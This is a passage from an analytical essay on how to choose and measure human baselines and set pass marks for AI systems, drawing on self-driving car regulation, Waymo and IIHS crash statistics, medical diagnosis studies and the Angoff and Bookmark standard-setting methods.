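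Some people had proposed a numerical safety target for self-driving cars, such as x% fewer collisions than human drivers, or a safety level similar to that of the safest x% of drivers. The Department for Transport declined to set one. Britain has too few self-driving cars to produce statistically significant results soon, risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had trouble recording collisions reliably. Collision figures are also available only after the cars are on the road, so they can't help a minister decide whether to allow the cars there in the first place.

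These are good reasons not to use a numerical pass mark for authorisation, but weaker reasons to have none at all, because the Act also requires a yearly report on how the cars perform, and by then there will be collisions to count.

The draft has ten principles about behaviour instead of a number, such as that cars should obey traffic law, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, and interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists. The tenth principle comes closest to defining the reference group. If a company relies on a comparison with human drivers, its data should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should adequately represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow the rules. A company could at least start collecting data on that basis.

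#### What the public thought it was agreeing to

The government also paid for six workshops with members of the public, which the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes. The 84 participants met in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers in separate workshops. They heard from experts, discussed casualty figures and sorted road incidents according to how a careful and competent driver would have handled them.

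The share of participants who thought that the careful and competent driver was a reasonable benchmark for self-driving cars rose from 37.9% before the workshops to 72.6% afterwards. Most of the change came from people who had been unsure, whose share fell from 44.8% to 16.7%. The share who said no fell from 17.2% to 10.7%. The researchers warn that the participants are not a statistically representative sample of the country.

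Another reason not to read this as public approval of the standard is that participants accepted it only when they understood that it was higher than that of an average driver. The organisers had shown them a graph of driving quality with careful and competent driving as the "golden standard". Participants' own ideas of a careful and competent driver varied widely. In one group, some thought the phrase should mean the top 5% of drivers, while another participant thought half of all drivers qualified. A driving instructor with 22 years' experience wanted the cars to match an experienced instructor. Someone else said that a 17-year-old who had just passed the test could be careful and competent but would lack the experience of someone who had driven for 30 years.

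The researchers recommend that the official criteria equate the standard with "the very best drivers". The consultation promises only that the standard is higher than the average, which is a much weaker claim. The participants who came to accept the benchmark may have had the very best drivers in mind.

The transport technology association ITS UK supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (10 September 2026), but argued that it needed clear definitions, objective metrics and practical requirements for evidence.

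### The same driver in other countries' rules

On 24 June 2026, a week after the British consultation opened, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a car's automated driving must match or exceed that of a competent human driver. The draft regulation, which the Department for Transport quotes, refers to a competent and careful driver, as British law does, and calls this level of safety a "general concept".

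The rules have not taken effect as quickly as the first reports suggested. UN News reported that they were expected to enter into force in about a month, whereas the expected date in the British consultation had been early 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still refers to a draft regulation. According to the notice, the regulation will bind the countries in the underlying agreement except those that object or give notice that they won't apply it. The adopted text is now UN Regulation No. 185, and a list of documents on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, shows that Britain was still raising points for clarification in October.

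The regulation doesn't settle who the competent and careful driver is. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises explanatory guidance that Britain had proposed on this point in May. Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they interpret and apply the standard, allowing for differences between countries. They could use a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours. This is practical, but it lets manufacturers help choose the drivers their systems are compared with. A regulator that allows this should at least ask what the result would have been with a stricter choice.

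National authorities already interpret the idea differently. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering an approach for lane-keeping systems that defines the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners, a standard well above passing a driving test. British officials have instead adapted the framework that examiners use to assess ordinary drivers. China's first mandatory standard for highly automated cars, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, requires them to be as safe as a "qualified and attentive" driver, according to China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026). That seems to mean a licensed driver who is watching the road, which may be a lower bar than the Dutch one. The same car, driving in the same way, could probably meet one authority's standard and fail another's.

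### Median clinicians and expert panels

Medicine has not settled on a single reference group either. The FDA's discussion paper lists both a median clinician and a panel's consensus as possible comparators. By the arithmetic above, if pharmacists each err in 6% of cases, an AI that errs in 3% would make half as many errors as the median pharmacist but could still make three times as many as a panel of three.

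The median clinician is a suitable comparison for a tool that does what one clinician now does alone. With it, a hospital can learn whether the AI is at least as good as half of its clinicians. Even if the AI is, patients who would otherwise have seen someone from the better half may do worse. A consensus panel is a suitable comparison for decisions that doctors already make together. But investigators also use panels to set the reference answers, and a panel that has done so can't be compared with the AI on the same cases, because it would score 100%.

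Either comparator also needs a specialty. An AI might read an unusual heart rhythm better than the median family doctor but worse than the median cardiologist. If the AI will help family doctors decide whom to refer, it is naturally compared with family doctors, but if it will replace the referral, it should be compared with the cardiologist the patient will no longer see. No single group of clinicians is the right comparison for a symptom checker that people use at home, because some of its users would otherwise have seen a doctor, some would have searched the web and some would have done nothing.

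A proposal in the medical journal JAMA in April 2026 would require AI to reach the median score of human test-takers. This rule is easy to state and check, but the median depends on which test-takers are counted. On Martínez's figures for the bar exam, the median would have been about 264 among February takers, 282 among July takers, 288 among first-time takers and just over 300 among those who passed. GPT-4 scored 298, which is above the first three medians but below the last. The February median is below the usual passing score of 270, so an AI could have matched it and still failed the exam. A rule of this kind should specify the sitting and whether repeat takers count, and preferably limit the group to people who went on to qualify.

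### Educated adults, all of humanity and the best expert

The choice is harder for general abilities such as reasoning or learning, because no profession specializes in them. For these abilities, Google DeepMind compares AI with a sample of educated adults. This is a sensible group for testing whether a system can do what people with a reasonable amount of schooling can do, and researchers can recruit and test such people. But "educated" needs a specific definition, since university graduates would set a higher bar than people who only finished secondary school. A good result also has little bearing on whether a system is fit for a particular job, since one that only matched educated adults at checking morphine doses would be dangerous on a hospital ward.

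Researchers have also tried to scale test scores to the world's population. A result such as "better than 99% of humanity" is appealing because it seems not to depend on who took the test, but it is a very low standard for specialised subjects. Most people have never studied pharmacology, so a system could outscore nearly all of them and still know less about it than a second-year student.

The bigger problem is that nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity on these questions. The attempt used language models to extrapolate, so part of the human baseline came from the kind of system it is meant to judge. If the models misjudge how people without much schooling would answer, the baseline will be wrong, and only testing those people would reveal the error. Such a scale may be good enough for plotting rough trends over time, but not for setting a pass mark.

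At the other extreme, TasteVal uses the best expert as its baseline. This suits a claim that AI has overtaken people at a task, because an AI that beats only the median expert is still worse than many people. It also suits work in which one outstanding judgement is worth more than many adequate ones. It is too strict for most deployments. If a hospital rejected every AI checker worse than the best pharmacist in the country, it would keep relying on its own pharmacists, who don't meet that standard either.

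### A rule for choosing

A reasonable default is to compare the AI with the people who would do this work, for these users, if the organisation rejected the system. They should be working with their usual hours, tools and interruptions. For the dose checker, these people are the hospital's own ward pharmacists.

The default is too lenient when the present service falls below what the organisation would defend in public. The remedy is to also compare the AI with careful practitioners and require it to meet both standards, as the 2024 Act does for cars. The hospital might define careful pharmacists as those who follow its checking procedure in full and are not working beyond their normal hours. That is narrower than "careful and competent", but the hospital could use staff records to identify who qualifies. If the records could not show this, the hospital should not claim to have measured the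 AI against that group.

Choosing any other group needs a reason based on how people will use the AI. An organisation should choose a panel if a panel would otherwise decide, and the borderline practitioner if the AI will get the same supervision as a beginner. It should choose the general public for things people now do for themselves, and the best expert when someone claims that the AI surpasses everyone. It should not choose a group just because the group is easy to recruit or its scores are already online. GPT-4 was compared with the February retakers for this kind of convenience.

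The written justification can be short, but it should state who belongs to the group, whom the hospital left out, and why. Like the pass mark, it should predate the AI's results. The hospital should also name the next most plausible group in advance and report the AI's result against that group too. If the AI beats the ward pharmacists in an ordinary week but loses to the same pharmacists when they are rested and following the procedure, the managers should know both results, because they may decide the money is better spent on fixing the rota.

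## Measure how often those people err

The hospital can measure how often its pharmacists err by using a controlled test or field records. In a controlled test, everyone checks the same prescriptions, for which the scorers already have reference answers. The test reveals every error, but pharmacists may check more or less carefully than they would on a busy ward. Field records, such as incident reports and patients' notes, describe real work but contain only the errors that somebody noticed and wrote down. Software can log everything it does, so the hospital can easily end up comparing a full count of the AI's errors with a partial count of the pharmacists' errors.

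### Designing a controlled test

The pharmacists and the AI should check the same prescriptions, because one set can easily be harder than another. The set should also resemble the ward's usual mix, because a pharmacist who sees a dangerous dose every few minutes will probably be more alert than one who sees one or two a day. Without adding extra dangerous doses, testers would need 10,000 prescriptions to get 100 dangerous ones at a rate of 1%. Scorers should apply the same rules to every answer, without knowing which came from the AI.

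Pharmacists who volunteer for a test are likely to be more confident than those who decline, so the hospital should test everyone in the reference group or draw names at random, and report how many refused. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, a 2026 study of an AI system called MIRA, is unusually clear about who took part. One group consisted of four specialists from a German university hospital with 7 to 11 years in practice. The other was a mixed group of six, including a doctor who had just qualified and a radiologist with 12 years' experience. These details let readers see that an average for the second group doesn't describe any particular kind of doctor.

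Participants also need practice cases, or the test will partly measure how quickly they learn the software. Testers should pay them roughly their normal hourly rate, since a flat fee per case rewards rushing. With a large bonus for accuracy, the test would measure what pharmacists can do when they try unusually hard. The time limit should match what the job normally allows, and testers should record how long people take.

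The hardest choice is which tools to permit. In the MIRA study, doctors worked under the same conditions as the AI, which is the right design for learning which of them reasons better from the same information. But the hospital is comparing the AI with its pharmacists' usual work, so the pharmacists should get the same cases as the AI but also have their dosing handbooks and a colleague to ask.

#### How many people, and how many cases

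An average can look far more precise than it is when a few people supply all the answers. Of the ten pharmacists in the previous section, nine err in 3% of cases and the tenth errs in 23%. If each rate comes from 100 prescriptions and these are the hospital's only pharmacists, their average error rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval (a range that allows for chance) of about 3.7% to 6.3%. If the hospital instead drew them from a much larger workforce, the interval widens to roughly 0.5% to 9.5%, because the average depends heavily on whether the draw included someone like the tenth pharmacist. Testing more pharmacists would narrow this interval, but giving each one more prescriptions would barely change it.

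In *AgentClinic*, a benchmark in which AI models question a simulated patient and then make a diagnosis, the human baseline came from three doctors, who averaged 54%, plus or minus 28.5 points. Eight of the eleven models tested scored within that range, between 29% and 62%. The models' margins were only about 2 to 4 points. The best model scored higher than the doctors' average, but a sample of three gives almost no information about doctors in general.

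The cases used to measure human error are a sample, just as the people are. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 27 mid-career and 15 senior orthopaedic doctors each judged the same 40 cases. That makes 1,680 diagnoses, but a few unusual cases could still shift everyone's score. The hospital should therefore report the number of people and the number of cases separately, and show each person's error rate as well as the average.

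### Microsoft's test of medical diagnosis

Microsoft's work on an AI system called MAI-DxO shows how much the rules for human participants can change a result. The system simulates a panel of doctors discussing a case. In the test, it has to ask for information, order examinations and revise its opinion before settling on a diagnosis. The benchmark also estimates the cost of the examinations.

In 2025 Microsoft published results for an early version, MAI-DxO, on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which are much harder than a doctor's usual work. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% correctly, while 21 American and British generalists averaged 19.9%. Mikhail (2025) reports in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases* that the doctors had between 5 and 20 years' experience,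 under a headline saying the AI was four times more accurate. But the doctors had to work without textbooks, search engines or colleagues, which few would do when faced with a baffling illness.

The version published in Science on 22 October 2026 dealt with part of this objection. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 83% of the hard cases right, compared with 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and online references and 22% for doctors who could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the AI scored 80% and doctors 47%.

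Access to references raised the doctors' score by 14 points, from 22% to 36%. The AI made 3.8 times as many correct diagnoses as doctors without references, and 2.3 times as many as doctors with them. The change looks smaller when measured by errors. Doctors without references made 4.6 times as many errors as the AI (78% against 17%), and doctors with references made 3.8 times as many (64% against 17%). A report should give the underlying rates, since either ratio could be used as a headline.

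The 36% is still not the rate at which patients with these illnesses get the right diagnosis. A generalist who was stuck would normally refer the patient to a specialist, but Microsoft compared its simulated panel with individual doctors, not specialist teams. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, though they were also simulations, and neither set measured whether patients would recover. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to compare the AI's assessments of real patients with doctors' independent ones.

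Even so, gaps of 47 and 33 points are too large to attribute to the lack of colleagues without evidence that colleagues help that much. The results are good evidence that MAI-DxO diagnoses cases presented in this way better than a generalist working alone.

### What to report about the participants

Readers can make such distinctions only if the report describes the human baseline. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain that AI developers sometimes call a model "above human average" without defining the expertise of the humans in question. They propose a reporting standard, developed with advice from 23 experts, for tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The standard's questions about human baselines would suit almost any task.

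Under STREAM, a report should describe the participants and how the testers recruited them. It should give statistics on their performance and explain how the human test differed from the AI's. It should also describe how the testers elicited that performance, which in practice means the instructions, time, incentives and tools they gave participants. Developers who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, then offer another comparison and explain it.

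The hospital could meet these requirements in a short paragraph: "All ten ward pharmacists took part, during paid working hours. After 20 practice cases, each checked the same 500 prescriptions as the AI, using our usual software and dosing handbook. They could not phone the prescriber, although on the ward they do so for about one prescription in 30. Individual error rates ranged from 3% to 23%." Readers can then see that the test probably makes the pharmacists look somewhat worse than they are.

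STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. A badly designed test could meet every requirement, but critics would at least be able to see its flaws.

### Counting errors in real work

Field records cover real work rather than artificial tests, but calculating an error rate requires both a count of errors and a measure of how much work was done, and organisations often have poor data on one or the other. The hospital's incident reports will include the overdose that put a patient in intensive care but omit most errors that did no visible harm. To estimate how many are missing, the hospital could have a second pharmacist recheck a random sample of old prescriptions. If the recheck finds 60 errors and the incident reports contain 6 of them, the reports capture about a tenth of errors.

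The most thorough comparisons of this kind concern self-driving taxis, because American regulators require their operators to report crashes and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its public safety page, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Most of the work behind that figure went into estimating the human crash rate.

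#### Matching the crashes and the miles

Waymo first identifies the kinds of crash that appear in both sets of records. Until June 2025, federal rules required operators to report almost any contact that caused damage, whereas drivers usually have to tell the police only about an injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag. It excludes incidents in which its car was legally parked or nothing touched it, because police data would not count a vehicle in either case.

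Waymo then takes human crashes and human miles from the same cities, counting only passenger vehicles on the types of road its taxis used, which excludes freeways. Crashes and miles need the same restrictions. If Waymo removed freeway crashes but kept freeway miles, it would divide the remaining crashes by too many miles and make people look safer than they are.

Crash rates also vary within a city. Suppose people crash once per million miles in the quiet half of a city and five times per million miles in the busy half, and divide their driving equally between them. Their overall rate is 3. A taxi company that does 80% of its driving in the busy half should be compared with a human rate of 4.2 (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5). Waymo uses a statistical model to adjust the human rate in this way.

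The last step corrects for unreported crashes. The federal road safety regulator estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so 100 reported crashes imply about 147 in total (100 ÷ 0.68). Waymo applies this correction only to injury crashes, because nobody has a comparable estimate for airbag crashes. The national figure may be wrong for a particular city, and Waymo acknowledges that the correction's uncertainty is hard to calculate.

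The correction makes little difference. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the corrected human rate of 3.77. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would be 74% lower. Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer airbag crashes, for which the human rate was not corrected.

#### Results by type of crash

An earlier study of Waymo's data, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and divided crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent than for human drivers (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). The reductions were also statistically significant for injury crashes involving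 pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and single vehicles, and for secondary crashes.

Kusano and colleagues found no significant increase in any of the 11 crash types. This is weak reassurance for the rarer types, because they had so few crashes that a real increase could go undetected.

The breakdown is useful because an average could hide a type of crash that the cars have more often than people do. It also shows where the cars improve on people least. In Waymo's figures up to June 2026, rear-end crashes causing injury were only 48% less frequent than for people. A self-driving car has limited control over whether the driver behind hits it. There were 88 of these crashes, almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

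### An independent count

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study accounted for unreported crashes by removing the self-driving cars' crashes that a person would not have reported, instead of adding the crashes that people fail to report.

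They started with 1,692 federal reports from all operators between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, involved a person driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car being struck by a parking gate. For each of the remaining 736, they read the description and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had not had expensive sensors or a well-known brand. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and kept all 159. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

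Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

That interval allows for chance but not for the choice of which crashes to count, which affects the estimate far more. The sample of 736 included 372 incidents involving driverless Waymo cars. Counting all 372 would give about 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate, while counting only the 25 that the researchers were sure about would give 0.5, 88% below it.

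Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs in the reports that police were involved, which they found in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest, which they excluded. They infer that their method was conservative, meaning it probably counted too many of Waymo's crashes, but the percentages don't quite support this. The excluded group was large enough that 16% of it comes to about 92 incidents, slightly more than the 88 or so in the two groups they kept. Police may be more likely to get involved when a car has no driver, but the true figure could be somewhat less favourable to Waymo than 68%.

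The results also varied widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than people's. The Austin data are compatible with a rate anywhere from 87% lower than people's to almost four times as high.

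### Why the estimates differ

The difference between 68% and 82% comes mainly from counting different crashes. The IIHS figure of 68% includes crashes that only damaged property, while Waymo's 82% includes only those with an injury. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, nearly the same as Waymo's.

The agreement is weaker city by city. This table gives injury crashes per million miles. The city reductions in the IIHS column are calculated from the IIHS's published rates.

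| | IIHS: Waymo | IIHS: people | Reduction | Waymo: own cars | Waymo: people | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 77% | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| All cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The rates for Waymo's own cars differ partly because they cover different periods, and partly because Waymo counts any alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues usually left out a crash if somebody complained of pain but then left the scene. Their city figures are also based on very few crashes (seven in Phoenix, five in San Francisco and two in Los Angeles).

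The human rates for San Francisco stand out most because one is more than five times the other. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would lower its human rate from 6.71 to about 4.6, still 3.6 times the IIHS figure. Geography probably explains most of the remaining gap. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo did not then operate, while Waymo weighted its human rate towards the streets where its taxis drive most.

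Waymo's approach is better in principle, because the people its taxis replace would have been driving on the same streets. But it relies on a model built by the company being assessed, whereas anyone can repeat the IIHS calculation with public data. If Waymo's model is right about how dangerous central San Francisco is, the 35% reduction IIHS found there is too low. The reduction IIHS found in Phoenix may be too high, because Arizona's threshold for reporting damage was $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so the count of human crashes there includes more minor ones.

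Neither comparison is fully independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage for both. No one can make the same calculation for its competitors, because companies must report their crashes but not their miles (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

The injury figures also overstate how well the cars drive, because 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample involved a car with nobody in it, which left fewer people to be hurt. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public as long as the taxis don't add traffic, but it isn't a sign of better driving. Both human rates also include drunk and distracted drivers, so they don't show whether Waymo is safer than a careful and competent driver.

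Despite all this, two groups with different incentives, using different corrections, found that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do. The exact percentage for any one city is much less certain.

### Faults that make people look worse or better

Most of these problems leave traces in a report, including reports whose authors didn't notice them.

| Fault | Effect on people's results | How it shows in a report |
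|---|---|---|
| Participants lack their usual tools or colleagues | Worse | "Unaided" experts, or no list of permitted tools |
| Participants are new to the software | Worse | No practice cases, or scores that rise during the session |
| Participants rush | Worse | A flat fee per case, or times well below those of normal work |
| The AI saw the cases in training | Worse, by comparison | Published cases that are older than the model |
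| Only confident people take part | Better | No account of who refused |
| The testers drop low scorers | Better | Fewer people in the results than in the description of the sample |
| Dangerous cases are unusually common | Better | A much higher share of them than in real work |
| Records omit unnoticed errors | Better | Incident reports with no correction or recheck |
| The miles or cases come from somewhere harder or easier | Either | A city or hospital named without its roads or patients |
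| Too few people | Either | An average with no spread, or a number of cases but not of people |

Testers can't assume that faults in opposite directions cancel out. A tester who suspects a fault can often measure its effect by calculating the baseline both ways, as Microsoft did by testing doctors with and without references. If the AI passes against both baselines, the fault doesn't affect the decision.

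## Set the pass mark with a panel

The test measures how often the hospital's pharmacists err, but someone still has to decide how often a checker may err. In standard setting, a panel recommends that number. Panel members can estimate how a borderline pharmacist would do on each item (a single question or task), as in the Angoff and Bookmark methods. Or they can judge which people are competent and then look up those people's scores, as in the contrasting-groups and borderline-group methods. Hofstee's method adds a limit on how many candidates may fail.

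In most of these methods, the panel must first agree on what a borderline practitioner can do. Babcock's *Standard Setting Produces Fair Results on Initial Certification Exams* describes how panels do this for the American Board of Radiology. They list the traits of a candidate who would barely pass, such as practising safely, doing well with typical cases, and noticing that something is wrong without always knowing why. The same candidate may struggle with rare presentations. Panel members then take the exam before rating it.

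Such a list is more useful than a definition in terms of the pass mark. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (Kassab, Shadan and colleagues, 2026) defined the borderline student for its judges as one whose knowledge is "sufficient for borderline pass", which doesn't specify what the student knows. The hospital's panel might instead write that a borderline pharmacist catches a tenfold overdose of a common drug almost every time but often misses a rare interaction.

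### The Angoff method

William Angoff described this method in 1971 and credited it to a colleague, Ledyard Tucker. Each panel member estimates the probability that a borderline practitioner would get each item right. Zieky and Perie suggest that members who find probabilities awkward should imagine 100 borderline people and say how many would succeed. The pass mark is the sum, over all items, of the panel's average estimate:

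pass mark = Σᵢ (1/J) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ

Here pᵢⱼ is member j's estimate for item i, and J is the number of members. With five prescriptions and three members, the calculation might look like this.

| Prescription | Member A | Member B | Member C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold overdose of morphine | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Safe dose of a common antibiotic | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Paracetamol prescribed twice under two brand names | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
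| Normal dose for a patient with failing kidneys | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Normal dose made dangerous by a rare interaction | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Total | 3.60 | 3.15 | 4.05 | 3.60 |

The pass mark is 3.6 out of 5, or 72%. Member B alone would have set it at 63% and Member C at 81%. For tasks worth several points, such as a written explanation, members estimate the average number of points a borderline person would earn.

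Zieky and Perie recommend a middle course between voting and consensus. Panel members announce their estimates for an item, and if these differ by more than about 10 percentage points, someone with a high estimate and someone with a low one explain their reasons. All members may then revise their estimates, but they don't have to agree.

The mark is the score a borderline person would typically get, so about half of borderline people would fail. A hospital that wants to be confident of rejecting a borderline checker must set its mark above the panel's total.

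#### How well experts estimate difficulty

The method works only if experts can predict how borderline people will do, and the evidence is discouraging. Impara and Plake (1998), in *Teachers' Ability To Estimate Item Difficulty*, asked 26 sixth-grade teachers to predict how their own students, 724 in all, would do on a 50-item science test. The teachers knew both the material and the candidates, which few panels do, but their predictions were still not very accurate, and were worse for the borderline students than for the class as a whole.

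*Relations between observed item difficulty levels and Angoff minimum passing levels* (Goodwin, 1999) reported somewhat better results for borderline candidates. The judges' estimates correlated at 0.55 with those candidates' actual results, and Goodwin classed 61% of the estimates as accurate. The judges overestimated the performance of candidates as a whole by 12 percentage points on average. In Kassab and colleagues' study, ten lecturers rated 120 questions from a medical school exam, and their average estimates correlated at only 0.44 with the share of students who answered each question correctly.

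Poor estimates of single items don't necessarily produce a poor total. In *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method*, eight judges' estimates differed from the probabilities implied by a statistical model by 0.14 on average. If errors of that size were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they would mostly cancel out, and one judge's mark for a 100-item test would typically be off by about 1.4 points (0.14 × √100). If the errors were all in the same direction, the mark would be off by 14 points.

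The errors do follow a pattern. Panel members tend to overestimate how people will do on hard items and underestimate how they will do on easy ones, according to *The Bookmark Procedure for Setting Cut-Scores and Finalizing Performance Standards* (Lin, 2006). *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities* describes a similar tendency among novice judges to give middling estimates. The two errors offset each other on a school exam with a balance of easy and hard questions, but not on a hospital ward, where nearly every prescription is easy to check.

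Suppose a test has 990 easy prescriptions and 10 hard ones. A borderline pharmacist would get 99% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones right, making about 15 errors. If the panel estimates 95% and 60% instead, it will expect about 54 errors and set a pass mark that allows an error rate of 5.4% instead of 1.5%, though neither estimate is off by more than 10 points. For easy cases, the hospital should ask panel members how many prescriptions in 1,000 a borderline pharmacist would get wrong, because someone who casually writes "95%" might hesitate to write "50 errors".

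#### Remedies

*Standard-Setting* (Impara and Plake, 1997) presents as an alternative a simpler question that Angoff also proposed. Members say whether a borderline candidate would get each item right, and the mark is the number of times they say yes. This spares them from estimating probabilities, but it works badly when most items are easy. If a borderline pharmacist has a 95% chance of getting each of 100 prescriptions right, a sensible member will say yes every time, which sets the mark at 100 although the pharmacist's expected score is 95.

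Another remedy is to show the panel how real candidates did and let members revise their estimates. Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *The Impact of Examinee Performance Information on Judges' Cut Scores*, examined 18 panels for medical licensing exams and found that the data changed the pass marks and generally brought members closer to agreement. But closer agreement is an improvement only if members use the data to reconsider the borderline candidate, and they may just be copying the data.

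Clauser, Mee and Baldwin (2009), in *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise*, gave judges accurate data for some items and altered data for others. The judges changed their estimates substantially in both cases, so their expertise did not stop them from relying on false figures. A hospital that gives its panel inaccurate data on pharmacists should therefore expect a poor pass mark.

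Accurate data can mislead too, because they usually describe all candidates, while the panel has to think about borderline ones. *The influence of performance data on awarders estimates in Angoff awarding meetings* adds that members may feel pressure to conform to the group during discussion. But in a simulation described in *Insights into the Angoff method*, a second round of judging was redundant unless judges received new data.

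The hospital should collect one set of estimates before showing the panel any data. It can then show members how the pharmacists did on each case, highlight the results of those their supervisors consider barely competent, and ask for a second set. It should keep the pass marks from both sets. If seeing the data changes the mark a lot, the panel should be able to explain what it had misjudged.

### The Bookmark method

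In the Bookmark method, each panel member makes one decision instead of hundreds of estimates. Organisers order the items in a booklet by difficulty, based on how real people did on them. Each panel member works through the booklet and places a marker where a borderline person's chance of success falls below a set level, usually two in three. Three American researchers introduced the method in 1996, and Lin reports that 31 states had used it for school tests by 2003.

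To turn the marker into a score, the organisers use item response theory, a family of statistical models that places people and items on the same scale. In a simple version that ignores guessing, a person of ability θ has the following chance of getting an item of difficulty b right:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When the chance of success is plotted against ability, each item has an S-shaped curve, and harder items have curves further to the right. The organisers take the last item before the marker and find the ability at which its curve reaches two thirds. This ability is θ = b + 0.69, where b is the item's difficulty. The pass mark is the expected score on the whole test for a person of that ability.

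Suppose the marker comes after the third of the five prescriptions. The table shows the chances of success for someone exactly at the mark, first with the usual level of two thirds and then with a stricter one of 0.80.

| Prescription, easiest first | Difficulty (b) | Chance of success, level of 2/3 | Chance of success, level of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold overdose of morphine | −3 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
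| Safe dose of a common antibiotic | −2 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Paracetamol prescribed twice | −1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Patient with failing kidneys | 0 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Rare interaction | 1 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Expected score | | 3.1 (62%) | 3.6 (73%) |

The same marker position gives a pass mark of 62% or 73%, depending on the chance of success that panel members are told to look for. Baldwin, Margolis and colleagues (2019), in *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting*, randomly assigned experts to use either 0.67 or 0.80, and the two groups produced substantially different marks. In theory, the marks should come out about the same, because fewer items qualify at 0.80 and members using it should place the marker earlier.

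The level of two thirds has a technical justification. Under the model, a correct answer is most informative about ability when the chance of giving it is (c + 2)/3, where c is the chance of guessing right. The developers set c to zero, which gives two thirds. This is a reason to use the number in test design, but it doesn't establish how reliable a hospital pharmacist should be, and most patients would be alarmed by a pharmacist with a two in three chance of catching a dangerous dose.

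The choice of items also affects the pass mark. Clauser, Baldwin and colleagues (2017), in *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments*, gave experts booklets of differing difficulty. The pass marks differed systematically between booklets, although consistent judges would have set the same one with any booklet. Panel members may be choosing a place in the booklet that feels right, such as somewhat past the middle, instead of asking what a borderline person can do.

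The method also needs many people. Lin reports that its developers called for at least 18 panel members, preferably 24, working in small groups over three rounds. Before the final round, the panel members learn what share of candidates would reach each level, and the median of their final markers sets the pass mark. To draw reliable curves, the hospital would need answers from far more people than its ten pharmacists.

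Ordering cases by difficulty can also hide which ones matter. *Standard Setting Methods* (Stone, 1995) describes a related procedure in which judges for a healthcare certification exam looked at items in order of difficulty and set the standard where basic content gave way to advanced content. Routine patient care fell below the line, while calculating drug doses fell above it, alongside new medical advances, because candidates found it hard. That may be reasonable in a job where someone else checks the arithmetic, but it would make no sense for a dose checker.

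### Contrasting groups and the borderline group

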